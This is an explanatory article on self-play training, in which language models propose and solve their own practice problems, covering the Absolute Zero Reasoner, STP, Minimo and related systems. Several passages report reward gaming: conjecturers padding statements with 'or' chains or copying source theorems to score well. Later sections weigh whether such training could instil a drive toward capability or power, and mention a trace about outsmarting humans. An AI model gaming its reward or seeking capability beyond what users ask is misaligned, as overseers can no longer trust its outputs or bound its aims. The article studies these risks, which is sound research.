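# Self-Play Language Models Rewarded for Proposing Learnable Problems

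## How a language model can set its own practice problems

In self-play training, a language model writes practice problems and tries to solve them, and a training program adjusts the model based on how well it does both. The model earns a reward for writing problems that are hard for it at its present level but still within reach. Researchers have built such systems since 2024, mostly for mathematics, programming and formal proof, where a computer can check an answer. They do this mainly because good problems are slow and expensive for people to write. The method also raises a safety question, because a system rewarded for finding its own next challenge looks a little like one trying to make itself more capable.

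### Problems with checkable answers

A language model starts as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a training program then samples several of the model's responses to a prompt, gives each one a number called a reward, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the higher-scoring responses more probable. The model is given no correct response to copy, so it learns only from differences in reward among responses it already produces at least some of the time.

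For years the reward usually came from a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning base models into assistants, replaced that network with a function that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A response earns 10 points if its final answer is right and nothing otherwise. In the version with 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose modestly, from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on a set of grade-school word problems and from 42.0 to 43.7 per cent on competition problems.

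RLVR removes the need for people to grade answers, but people still have to supply the problems. The *Tulu 3* training set held 29,946 prompts, about half of them from two existing collections of mathematics problems. For *DAPO* (2025), a later system from ByteDance and two universities, the developers gathered 17,000 problems by scraping the web and official competition pages and annotating by hand. They favoured or rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number that a simple rule could check. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, expect the effort of building such collections to become unsustainable as models improve, and suggest that a system beyond human ability might have little to learn from human problems. The second concern is speculative, but there is some evidence for the first, because a fixed collection becomes less useful as training proceeds.

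### Why a problem can teach nothing

The solve rate, written p, is the share of sampled attempts at a problem that are correct. For example, the answer to "What is the remainder when 7 to the power 100 is divided by 13?" is 9. If the model makes eight attempts and two of them give 9, p is 2/8, or 0.25.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, updates the model by comparing these attempts with one another. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward (1 for right, 0 for wrong), then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the reasoning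 in the two correct attempts more probable and that in the other six less probable.

If all eight attempts succeed, every reward is 1, the average is 1, and every difference is zero. If all eight fail, every reward is 0, the average is 0, and every difference is again zero. In both cases, the network learns nothing from the rewards, even though the computer has generated eight solutions. *F-GRPO* (2026) says identical rewards give "zero learning signal". *Where Groups Split* (2026) uses groups of eight and assigns unanimous groups an advantage of zero.

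A fixed collection of problems becomes less useful as the model improves. *DAPO* found that the number of problems the model solved on every attempt rose throughout training, so fewer problems in each batch helped it learn. The method therefore kept sampling until the batch contained only problems the model solved on some attempts but not others. Added last, after several other improvements, this change raised the score on a 2024 competition exam from 42 to 50 per cent, the largest single gain in the paper's comparison.

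A measured solve rate is only an estimate. A problem that the model would solve one time in twenty still produces eight straight failures about two times in three, whereas eight attempts at a problem it would solve half the time include both successes and failures more than 99 times in a hundred. "Unsolvable" therefore always means unsolvable in some number of tries. The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves because the reward only marks answers right or wrong. A checker that gave partial credit, say for the fraction of software tests a program passes, could distinguish one failed attempt from another, so the model could learn even from problems it never fully solves. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* that researchers have done this for code, but that somebody still has to prepare the tests.

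### The loop

So the useful problems are hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough for it to sometimes solve, and they get harder as the model improves. In self-play, the model is responsible for adjusting the problems to its current ability.

In a typical round, a prompt asks the model, acting as the proposer, for a new problem, often with a few earlier ones as examples. A verifier, meaning whatever decides whether an answer is correct, then checks that the problem makes sense and determines the correct answer where it can. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, the verifier is a program that runs Python code; other systems use a proof checker or a majority vote among the model's own answers. Next, the model, now acting as the solver, attempts the problem several times, and the verifier marks each attempt. The training program rewards the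 solver for correct answers and the proposer according to how the solver did, updates the weights, and starts the next round with the updated model. *CompassPlay* (2026) states that the loop is attractive because it can carry training beyond a fixed stock of human-written problems.

Most systems give the proposer a learnability reward, which uses the solver's current solve rate as a proxy for how much it would learn. This takes little extra compute because the solver has to attempt the problems anyway. Sundaram and colleagues instead use a measured-progress reward. They train a copy of the solver on the proposed problems and reward the proposer for the copy's improvement on a separate set of hard problems. This reward is closer to the goal of improving the solver, but it requires many extra training runs.

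This family of systems has grown fast. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several, including R-Zero, which writes mathematical questions; Agent0, which adds tool use; and SPICE, which draws questions and reference answers from documents. These systems still depend on human work, even those advertised as needing no data. SPICE needs human-written documents, and a related system, R-Few, uses labelled examples. All of them start from a model pretrained on a vast amount of human text, including exercises. Sundaram and colleagues rely on this pretraining because a model that cannot solve a hard calculus problem may still have learned enough from it to write easy exercises on the chain rule.

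### Older versions of the idea

In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber was building agents that invent their own questions. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a design from 1997 to 2002 in which two opposing modules could each suggest an experiment, in the form of a small program, and bet on its outcome. If the other module took the opposite side of the bet, the program ran and the loser transferred internal reward to the winner. A module therefore gained reward from questions that it could answer and its opponent could not, and gained nothing from questions that both could answer.

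The 2011 PowerPlay framework drops the betting. It searches for a new task together with a change to the problem solver, and accepts the pair only if the old solver fails at the task, the new solver succeeds, and the new solver can still do everything the old one could. Because it takes the first such pair it finds, it tends to pick the simplest problem the old solver can't solve. Most of the computing time goes to the last condition, since checking that the solver has kept its old abilities can take far longer than finding a new one.

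The closest precursor to the language-model systems is the scheme in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017). Two policies named Alice and Bob take turns controlling the same body in a simulated world. Alice moves about, may flip a switch, and stops. Bob must then undo what Alice did or, in worlds that allow a reset, repeat it. Bob loses reward for every step taken, while Alice's reward grows with how much longer Bob takes than Alice did. Alice therefore earns the most by setting the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do.

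This worked as intended in a corridor of 25 positions. Alice began with easy, more or less random trips and set longer ones as Bob improved. When Alice instead kept moving at random, she helped Bob early in training but hurt his progress later, because he never practised long trips.

Alice proposes a task by carrying it out, so in an environment that resets, every task is certain to be possible. A problem written in words may be impossible to solve, which is why the verifier matters so much. Alice and Bob also have separate weights, and only Bob is used for the real task, so any habits Alice learned in training are not carried over. Some language-model systems keep this separation. Sundaram and colleagues, for example, start a teacher and a student as two copies of the same model and train each copy separately. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, by contrast, a single network plays both roles,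 so the network later used for other work is the same one that was rewarded for writing hard problems.

### Reward, role and drive

Rewarding a model for proposing learnable problems might give it a general drive toward harder problems and greater capability, or only a skill that it uses when a prompt asks for a problem. The two are easy to confuse because descriptions of these systems tend not to distinguish between a reward, a behaviour and a drive.

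The reward is a formula that a designer writes. In the system Zhao and colleagues describe, the program computes the reward from the solve rate after the proposer has finished writing, and the reward affects the network only by changing its weights. Their phrase for this, a model that learns to propose tasks "that maximize its own learning progress", sounds like a motive but refers to this calculation.

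The model's behaviour as proposer can differ from what the designer intended. If the formula gives the highest rewards for middling solve rates, the proposer could score well with long, tedious sums that the solver gets wrong half the time through carelessness, or with questions that have two readings. The solver would learn little from either.

A general drive would be a tendency to seek harder problems or more capability, even outside the proposer role and without being asked. For example, a model asked to tidy a spreadsheet might make the job harder for no reason the user gave, or try to acquire extra computing power to improve itself. A model that writes too hard a quiz when a teacher asks for one would be a much weaker example, because that looks like a proposer's habit carrying over to a similar request.

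Writers on AI disagree about how a reward shapes what a trained system goes on to pursue. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues that reward instills habits of computation in a network, and denies that the trained agent will come to value the reward itself above all. The pseudonymous writer gwern has argued the opposite for a broad range of algorithms, and the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* takes up the disagreement. Neither view settles what a model rewarded for proposing problems will pursue. If Turner is right, the main question is how widely the model uses the habits it learns as a proposer.

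Such habits do sometimes carry over to new settings. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simple game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such failures become less likely in systems with broad training. Self-play may reduce the risk further, since the prompt that asks for a problem is distinctive and a network could easily learn to show the habit only in response to it. That is a guess about what training will do, but experiments can test it.

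A general drive toward capability would matter because capability helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a related result, that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policies tend to keep power over the environment. An agent that seeks capability purely as a means has a reason to stop once more of it would no longer help with the task, but an agent that values capability for its own sake lacks that reason and might go on seeking it well beyond anything its users asked for.

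In the post *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Turner described how an agent might come to seek power for its own sake. Training repeatedly reinforces actions that gain power because they help finish tasks, until the network seeks power even where it serves no larger plan. Gwern replied that this looks no different from ordinary instrumental power-seeking, since any competent agent keeps some resources in reserve. Self-play is an interesting test of Turner's account because greater capability is what the proposer's reward is meant to approximate, not just a means the model picks up along the way.

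Still, Thorstad's main objection applies. An agent will not necessarily pursue something because it would be useful, let alone pursue it by any means necessary. Thorstad, for example, could use money for many goals but does not rob banks to get it. The argument from usefulness is a reason to test whether these models have a drive, but it is not a substitute for testing them.

Schmidhuber's 2011 paper closes with a warning against releasing a general version of PowerPlay on a network of computers, because such systems would be "only driven by a desire to increase their general problem-solving capacity" and might come into conflict with human intentions. The PowerPlay program is itself a search for new tasks, and it continues searching for as long as it runs. In language-model self-play, the search is part of a training script that someone eventually switches off, so any drive that remained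 would have to be in the model's weights.

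## Theorem provers that write their own conjectures

Some of the earliest language models to set their own practice problems worked in formal mathematics, where a proof checker serves as the verifier. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a proof written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows logically. Lean and Isabelle are widely used examples. Papers in this field call the proposer the conjecturer and the solver the prover, because the problems are conjectures, statements that have not yet been proved.

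A proof that the checker accepts shows that the conjecture is true, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether the conjecture is false or just too hard to prove. A conjecturer can therefore earn credit only for statements that the prover proves at least once.

### Minimo: starting from the axioms

Gabriel Poesia and colleagues described Minimo in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Minimo starts from the axioms of one area of mathematics and a network with random weights. Unlike the later systems, it is not pretrained on human text.

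A random network would normally produce gibberish. To prevent this, as Minimo's network writes a conjecture piece by piece, a second program blocks any continuation that can't lead to a grammatical statement. After "x +", for example, it would allow a number or a variable but not an equals sign. Every conjecture is therefore well formed, even in the first round, though it may be false, like "0 = 1".

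The same network then guides the search for a proof. Each point in the search has a finite list of legal steps, and the search mostly explores those the network rates as promising. If it finds a proof, Minimo scores the conjecture's difficulty by multiplying the probabilities the network gave to the steps of that proof. Six steps with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.53, an easy theorem, while six steps at 0.3 give about 0.0007, a hard one. This score needs only one proof, whereas a solve rate needs many attempts. The program labels the conjectures by difficulty and trains the network to write conjectures that fit a given label, so that it can generate hard ones in the next round. The threshold for a hard conjecture changes from round to round because the prover keeps improving.

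Most searches for hard proofs fail, especially early on, but Minimo also learns from the failures. For example, a failed attempt to prove that addition is commutative might still establish that 0 + x = x. The program relabels that result as if it had been the original goal, which yields a true statement with a complete proof. These relabelled examples train the network both to propose conjectures and to prove them, and Poesia and colleagues found that they made learning much more efficient.

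In propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, Minimo started from the axioms alone and improved both at writing true, challenging conjectures and at proving them. But these are small domains, and the training lasted only five rounds. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, also point out that Minimo's conjectures tended to become longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

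### STP: choosing barely provable statements

The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP; Dong and Ma, 2025) moved the idea to pretrained models and to the full languages of Lean and Isabelle. The standard way to train a prover at the time was expert iteration, in which the model attempts every theorem in a collection, the checker picks out the correct proofs, and the training program fine-tunes the model on them before the next round.

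Expert iteration stalls once the easy theorems are gone. At one point in Dong and Ma's Isabelle experiments, 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 theorems that the model had not yet proved produced 131 correct proofs, or about one in 19,000 attempts. Almost all the computing time went into failures that taught the model nothing. At the same point, the prover found at least one proof for 47 per cent or more of STP's own conjectures.

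STP first trains one model on libraries of human proofs to both write conjectures and prove them. For conjecturing, the model receives a lemma (a smaller result used in proofs) and a theorem whose proof uses it, and learns to write another theorem from the same file whose proof also uses the lemma. During self-play, the conjecturer receives a theorem the model has already proved, its proof, and usually a lemma from that proof. Markers in the prompt label the given theorem as easy and the one to be written as hard. The prover then tries 32 times to prove each new conjecture and each unproved theorem in the original collection.

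A conjecture qualifies for the conjecturer's training data if its solve rate is above zero and no higher than one quarter, which means one to eight successes in 32 attempts. The training program fine-tunes the conjecturer on the qualifying conjectures, so the reward acts as a filter and the model learns by imitating its own best conjectures. As the prover improves, statements it once proved one time in ten rise above the one-quarter limit and stop qualifying, which pushes the conjecturer towards harder ones.

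Dong and Ma added further conditions because the solve rate alone would admit many poor conjectures. The proof of a new conjecture must use the lemma in the prompt, which keeps the conjecture related to its source. They also divide the length of the shortest correct proof by the length of the statement and discard the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratios, since a long statement with a one-line proof is rarely interesting.

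Another safeguard was meant to keep the conjecturer's topics from narrowing. In early runs it generated mostly conjectures about algebraic manipulation, even when the source theorem came from number theory, partly because the original collection contained so many inequalities. Dong and Ma gave more weight to conjectures that resembled theorems the prover had not yet proved, measuring resemblance by comparing the model's internal representations of the statements. They also limited how often any one lemma could appear in the prompts. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), a later project on generating conjectures, still lists this narrowing among STP's weaknesses, along with unstable training as the mix of problems shifts.

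### What STP proved, and what came after

In 48 rounds with Lean, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. Over the whole run it proved 28.5 per cent of the theorems in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements that software had translated from ordinary mathematical language. The best earlier result, from expert iteration, was 13.2 per cent, but that system used a different model. Dong and Ma made a fairer comparison by running expert iteration themselves, from the same starting model and with the same number of proof attempts per round. STP again did clearly better.

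The 28.5 per cent also understates STP's performance, because many LeanWorkbook statements are false or lack a necessary assumption. Dong and Ma examined 20 statements that STP had not proved and judged only seven provable. If that small sample is typical, STP had proved roughly half of the provable statements.

The gains carried over to other problems. On miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics, STP proved 65.0 per cent of the theorems with 3,200 attempts at each. A model that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point with ordinary reinforcement learning proved 54.9 per cent. Part of STP's lead came from also practising on the benchmark's separate validation problems, and without them it scored 61.1 per cent. When Dong and Ma left proofs of the invented conjectures out of the final training, the score with 128 attempts fell from 61.2 to 58.3 per cent.

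Later provers have surpassed STP. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition, STP solved 8 of 644, while the previous best was 6. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the rankings from January 2026, when the benchmark had grown to 672 problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86, Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581 and Aleph Prover had solved 668. By September, several provers had solved all 672, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page reports averages of about $74 and six hours per problem. Developers now also compete on harder problems, such as those in the Lean website's formalisation leaderboard, where Axiom Prover led with 264 solved.

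We can learn little about the value of self-play from this comparison, because the newer provers differ from STP in many ways. STP writes a whole proof in one go, in at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments). The leading systems search at length and work as agents, building a proof from many smaller results.

### Hard but pointless conjectures

A statement can be hard to prove without being worth proving. One of Dong and Ma's sample conjectures states that if three positive numbers a, b and c add up to 1, then 1/a + 1/b + 1/c is at least 3/4, although the sum is never below 9. It adds an equally empty claim that a sum of fractions, each equal to 1, is at least 3/4. Other samples are more sensible. The conjecturer extended the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 to all higher powers, which is harder to prove but can be done with similar techniques.

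In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), who include both of STP's authors, studied what happens to the conjecturer over a much longer run. They used 3,323 theorems and a newer prover with 7 billion parameters. For each theorem still unproved, they asked the conjecturer for a simpler, related one. In one version, the conjecturer's reward depended only on the solve rate p. The reward was 1 − p, except that it was zero if the prover never succeeded or the conjecture was among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch.

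Under that reward, the conjecturer learned to write long chains of alternatives of the form "A or B or C". Late in training, more than 80 per cent of its conjectures had this form, compared with under 10 per cent of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Such a statement is true if any part is true, but the prover has to work out which part to prove, which probably made these conjectures difficult enough to earn reward.

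This conjecturer supplied more solvable practice problems than the improved version described below, yet the prover learned less from them. An even looser version, whose conjecturer never saw the unproved theorems, did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward was a proxy for usefulness, and over a long run it stopped tracking it. However, these runs used a solve-rate reward without STP's filters, so STP itself might have turned out differently.

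Bailey and colleagues' remedy was to add a third role, the guide. The guide, a copy of the same starting model, scores each conjecture for its relevance to the target theorem and for how cleanly it is written, and the program multiplies this score by the solve-rate reward. With the guide, the conjectures stayed close in style to the original theorems. For one theorem about triangles that required splitting into cases, the conjecturer proposed one of those cases, in which the order of the side lengths is fixed.

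The guide's measured benefit was modest. Bailey and colleagues estimated from the curve of theorems proved so far that training would level off at 67.1 per cent with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. This 1.6-point difference is only slightly above the 1.1 points below which they advise caution. The full method let the 7-billion-parameter prover solve more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. The guide also reintroduced human judgement, because the researchers wrote its instructions after reading generated problems and noting what was wrong with them.

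Keeping the conjecturer fixed also avoids the drift. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, takes this approach when it generates practice problems for a difficult theorem. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, a fixed conjecturer beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than a trained one, even one without the guide, because the prover could soon solve every problem it proposed.

*CompassPlay* rewarded a Lean conjecturer when training on its conjecture would push the prover's weights in a similar direction to training on the source theorem. The easiest way to earn this reward was to restate the source theorem, and by round 75, 96 per cent of the qualifying conjectures were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

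Chen and Li use a theoretical model to explain why proving more theorems is not enough. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover of a given type would succeed on both about equally often. If the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves at random from each theorem to its neighbours lets the number of provable theorems grow exponentially with the number of rounds. But those theorems could all be sums with larger and larger numbers. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of one the prover can already prove, and design a conjecturer that spreads out to increase this count. Their guarantees rest on idealised assumptions, including that the conjecturer can efficiently find a theorem's neighbours.

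### Without a checker

No proof checker exists for most requests to a language model, such as requests for advice or a summary. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces eva, a system for such requests. It samples several responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. When the best response scores far above the average or the worst one, eva treats the prompt as one the model can learn from, and its "creator" writes variations on it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, this raised the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 51.6 to 60.1 per cent with one training method and from 52.6 to 62.4 with another. But a large gap in scores can also mean that the reward model has misjudged a response, and eva has no independent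 way to check. STP trains its conjecturer by reward, but eva does not train its creator this way because Ye and colleagues worried that it would make training unstable. Instead, the creator selects promising prompts and rewrites them according to instructions.

### What the conjecturer learns

STP's conjecturer learns to take a theorem with its proof and write a related statement that the current prover will prove only occasionally. This requires some information about the prover's limits, which keep changing. The skill is still narrow, since the model uses it in one formal language and in response to one distinctive prompt.

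As the conjecturer in Bailey and colleagues' experiments drifted, it kept producing statements that met the formula for difficulty but no longer helped the prover much. If the reward had trained it to try to improve the prover, its conjectures should have stayed useful. The drift is evidence that the training instead taught it a style of writing that scored well.

A broader drive toward capability would have been unlikely to show in these systems. Minimo's network can produce only statements and proof steps. Bailey and colleagues' starting model had been trained so heavily on Lean that it followed instructions poorly, and at first only about half its responses to requests for a conjecture were usable. STP periodically returned to its base model and retrained it on all the correct proofs found so far, and it produced its final prover in a similar way. That prover therefore benefited from self-play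 mainly through the proofs, and much less through practice at writing conjectures.

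## The Absolute Zero Reasoner

In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues moved self-play from formal proof to Python programs with the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR). Its verifier, the Python interpreter, runs each proposed program and records the result, so every problem has a known correct answer before the solver sees it. The proposer can therefore write problems that it couldn't solve itself. When STP's prover failed on a conjecture, the conjecture might have been false or merely hard, because a proof checker can't establish the answer in advance.

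### Three puzzles from one program

AZR builds its problems from a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. In a deduction task, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that produces that output. In an induction task, it gets several input-output pairs and has to write the program.

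One example program takes a list of whole numbers from 0 to 4, replaces every number except 4, and adds up the results. It replaces 0 with 2, 1 with 3, 2 with 1 and 3 with 0. The list [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 1, 0], which adds up to 4.

A deduction task could give the solver this program and the list [2, 2, 0, 1]. The solver makes the swaps, adds 1 + 1 + 2 + 3, and answers 7. An abduction task could give it the program and the output 7. The interpreter then runs the program on the solver's list and accepts the list if the result is 7. Comparing the solver's list with the proposer's would mark some correct answers wrong, because several lists give 7, including [4, 1] and [2, 2, 0, 1].

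Zhao and colleagues print the model's output for an induction task based on this program. For induction, the proposer receives a program from the store of earlier tasks and writes ten inputs for it and a message to the solver. Here the inputs were ten lists, from [0] to [1, 2, 3, 0, 4], and the interpreter ran the program on each. In the message, the proposer said only that the function turns a list of integers into a single integer, and asked the solver to find the rule.

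The solver's prompt contains the message and the first five pairs: [0] gives 2, [1, 2, 3] gives 4, [4, 1] gives 7, [2, 1, 0] gives 6, and [3, 0, 2, 4] gives 7. If the solver guesses that each number has a fixed replacement and that the output is the sum of the replacements, these pairs are just enough to work out all five replacements. The first pair shows that 0 becomes 2. The fourth then shows that the replacements for 1 and 2 add up to 4, so the second means that 3 becomes 0, and the other three follow by algebra. The interpreter also tests the solver's program on the five hidden pairs, such as [1, 1, 1], which should give 9, so a program that only listed the five visible answers would fail.

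The message is included because infinitely many programs fit any handful of examples. The prompt's only restriction on the message is that it can't contain the code itself, and some messages reveal far more than this one. In a second example, the message describes the entire calculation: sort the list, multiply each element by a number that depends on its position, and add up the products. The task then becomes writing code from a description instead of finding a rule.

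The solver's response to the second example also contains faulty reasoning that the interpreter doesn't check. The response gets several sums wrong, suggests that the outputs in the problem may be mistaken, and lists "corrected" values, two of which are false. Because the final program is correct, the response receives the full reward under AZR's rules, and the update makes the faulty reasoning more probable along with the program.

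### Writing and checking a problem

A round begins with a prompt that asks for a problem of one type. For deduction and abduction, the prompt includes six stored problems, picked at random, and asks for one that differs from them. It describes the new problem as "meant to be an I.Q. test" and gives a good deal of advice on making it hard. The advice is that the program should make the reader track changing values over many steps, and that it could use data structures such as trees and queues, or techniques such as recursion, in which a function calls itself.

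When AZR writes a hard problem during training, it is following instructions. Its proposer reward depends on how hard the problem is, but the model can earn that reward only when the prompt asks for a challenging problem. Training never rewards it for making other tasks harder than the user wanted.

Each proposal then has to pass three checks. The program must run on its input without an error and return something. It must not use banned Python modules, including those for random numbers, dates and times, and starting other processes. Finally, it must return the same output twice in a row, because an answer that changes between runs can't be used for marking. Two runs are a weak test, since a program that simulated a coin toss would pass half the time, but the ban on random numbers and clocks should remove most such programs first. The ban also partly protects the machine running the code,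 though Zhao and colleagues recommend outside services for safer execution.

Every valid problem goes into a store called a buffer, even if it earned the proposer no reward. The first entry is a function that returns its input unchanged. Starting from this example, the base model writes a few hundred more problems before training begins. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without the example, and that they included it to show that the buffer can begin with existing programs.

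During training, the examples in the prompts come from the buffer, so the model's new problems build on its old ones. If the proposer writes too few valid problems in a round, the program makes up the difference with problems from the buffer. Zhao and colleagues also tried using recent problems as examples, but saw signs that training might collapse, so they settled on choosing uniformly from the whole buffer.

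### Rewards and updates

Zhao and colleagues write the aim of training as one quantity to maximise:

J(θ) = average of (r_propose + λ × r_solve)

θ stands for the network's weights, r_propose for the reward for writing a problem, and r_solve for the reward for answering it. The average runs over the prompts, the problems the proposer writes in response, and the solver's answers. The number λ, which can't be negative, sets how much solving counts relative to proposing. In this general scheme, r_propose stands for how much the model would improve by training on the problem. AZR replaces that quantity with a learnability reward.

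To estimate the solve rate p, the model attempts each new problem eight times. The proposer's reward is:

- r_propose = 0, if p = 0 or p = 1
- r_propose = 1 − p, otherwise

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, 0.5 for one it gets right in four, and 0.125 for one it gets right in seven.

The solver scores 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a response that breaks the format. The format requires the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, with markers around each. For the proposer, the format also includes the three validity checks, so a program that crashes counts as a formatting error and scores −1, while a valid problem that the solver never solves scores 0.

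GRPO turns rewards into updates by comparing several attempts at the same problem. AZR's update uses only one response to each prompt, so it compares that response with others in the batch that have the same role and task type. Two roles and three task types make six groups, each with its own average reward and standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues call this Task-Relative REINFORCE++, after the existing REINFORCE++ method, which uses one average for the whole batch.

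Suppose half the solver's deduction answers in a batch are right and half are wrong but well formatted. The rewards are 1 and −0.5, the average is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.75, so a right answer gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If only one induction answer in five is right, the average is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so a right answer gets +2. The separate groups give a right answer more weight on the type of task where right answers are rarer. With a single average for the whole batch, right answers of both types would get the same advantage.

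Unlike GRPO, this rule still produces an update from a problem the model always solves, because a correct answer scores above the average of its group. That update mostly strengthens what the model already does. The zero reward at p = 1 is therefore a choice about which problems are worth practising, not a requirement of the update rule.

The updates from both roles change the same weights. AZR leaves out a penalty, common in reinforcement learning for language models, that discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point.

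### Results from 2025

Zhao and colleagues trained several models from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and one from Meta's Llama family. The "coder" versions of Qwen2.5 had extra pretraining on code. They tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, and the overall score weights the two subjects equally. The models were small even for 2025, so how much their scores changed with training is more informative than the scores themselves.

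| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (not coder), 7 billion | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
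| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

The most surprising result is the improvement in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter coder model practised only on puzzles about code, yet it gained 15.2 points in mathematics and 5.0 in coding. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 54.0 to 72.6 per cent. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, it rose from 6.7 to 20.0 per cent, but the exam has only 30 problems, so this is a rise from two correct answers to six. Most of the coding gain came from one benchmark, LiveCodeBench, where it rose from 19.9 to 31.7.

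Zhao and colleagues argue that self-play transfers unusually well by comparing AZR with six models that other groups had trained on human-written coding problems. Those models gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The comparison overstates AZR's advantage, because four of the six started from versions of Qwen2.5 already tuned to follow instructions, which were much better at mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from the same coder model as AZR gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than AZR's 15.2.

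AZR's best 7-billion-parameter model also had the highest overall score among models of its size trained by reinforcement learning without worked solutions to imitate. It scored 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the previous best, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and beat the best rival in coding by 0.3 points. But Open-Reasoner-Zero had started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 model and trained on 57,000 human-written problems. AZR reached 46.8 from the same starting point. Several models trained on human-written mathematics were also better than AZR at mathematics, with averages of up to 45.8.

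The larger coder models gained more, which Zhao and colleagues take as an encouraging sign for scaling. But they tested only three sizes, and the 14-billion-parameter model started no higher overall than the 7-billion one and scored lower in mathematics. Base models often fail to format answers as a test requires, so the larger model's low starting score may understate its ability. If so, part of its gain came from learning to format answers.

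The small gain for Llama has at least two possible explanations. Zhao and colleagues think AZR helps more when the starting model is more capable. The Qwen models may also be unusually easy to improve. Wingard, in *reproducing absolute zero*, points to experiments in which Qwen models got better even with spurious rewards. A version of Llama trained on 8,500 human-written mathematics problems gained 4.5 points, only slightly more than with AZR. The Llama AZR run also produced the much-quoted trace about outsmarting humans.

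These results don't show whether any of the models learned to solve problems that were previously out of reach. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* that AZR stays within the limits of its base model.

Wingard and two teammates tried to reproduce AZR in about five days for a course project. They used a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced general Python functions with one family of problems in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 rounds of training. But the solver practised on problems the team had generated in advance whenever the proposer's problems were badly formatted, which they were until about round 180. When the proposer learned the format, the solver's accuracy fell. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on the team's problems,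 so the experiment provides little evidence about self-play.

### Which parts mattered

Zhao and colleagues retrained the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with parts of the system removed. The full system averaged 38.4 in mathematics, compared with 33.3 without induction tasks and 32.0 with only deduction tasks, in which the model predicts a program's output. Coding scores fell by a point or less in both cases. Deduction tasks alone therefore raised the mathematics average 4.5 points above the base model's 27.5, and the other two task types added another 6.4.

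The three task types seem to exercise different habits. On deduction tasks, the trained model steps through the program and writes down intermediate values. On abduction tasks, it tries one input after another until the output matches, and its responses to these tasks lengthened the most during training. Both habits are useful in mathematics, which might explain some of the transfer from code.

Removing the stored examples from the proposer's prompt hurt performance about as much as removing induction tasks. With a fixed prompt and no examples, the mathematics average fell to 33.1, perhaps because the problems became less varied. Training only the solver had a smaller effect, lowering the overall average by 1.4 points. Each of these figures seems to come from a single training run, and solving one more AIME problem raises the mathematics average by about 0.6 points, so small differences between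 the figures are not reliable.

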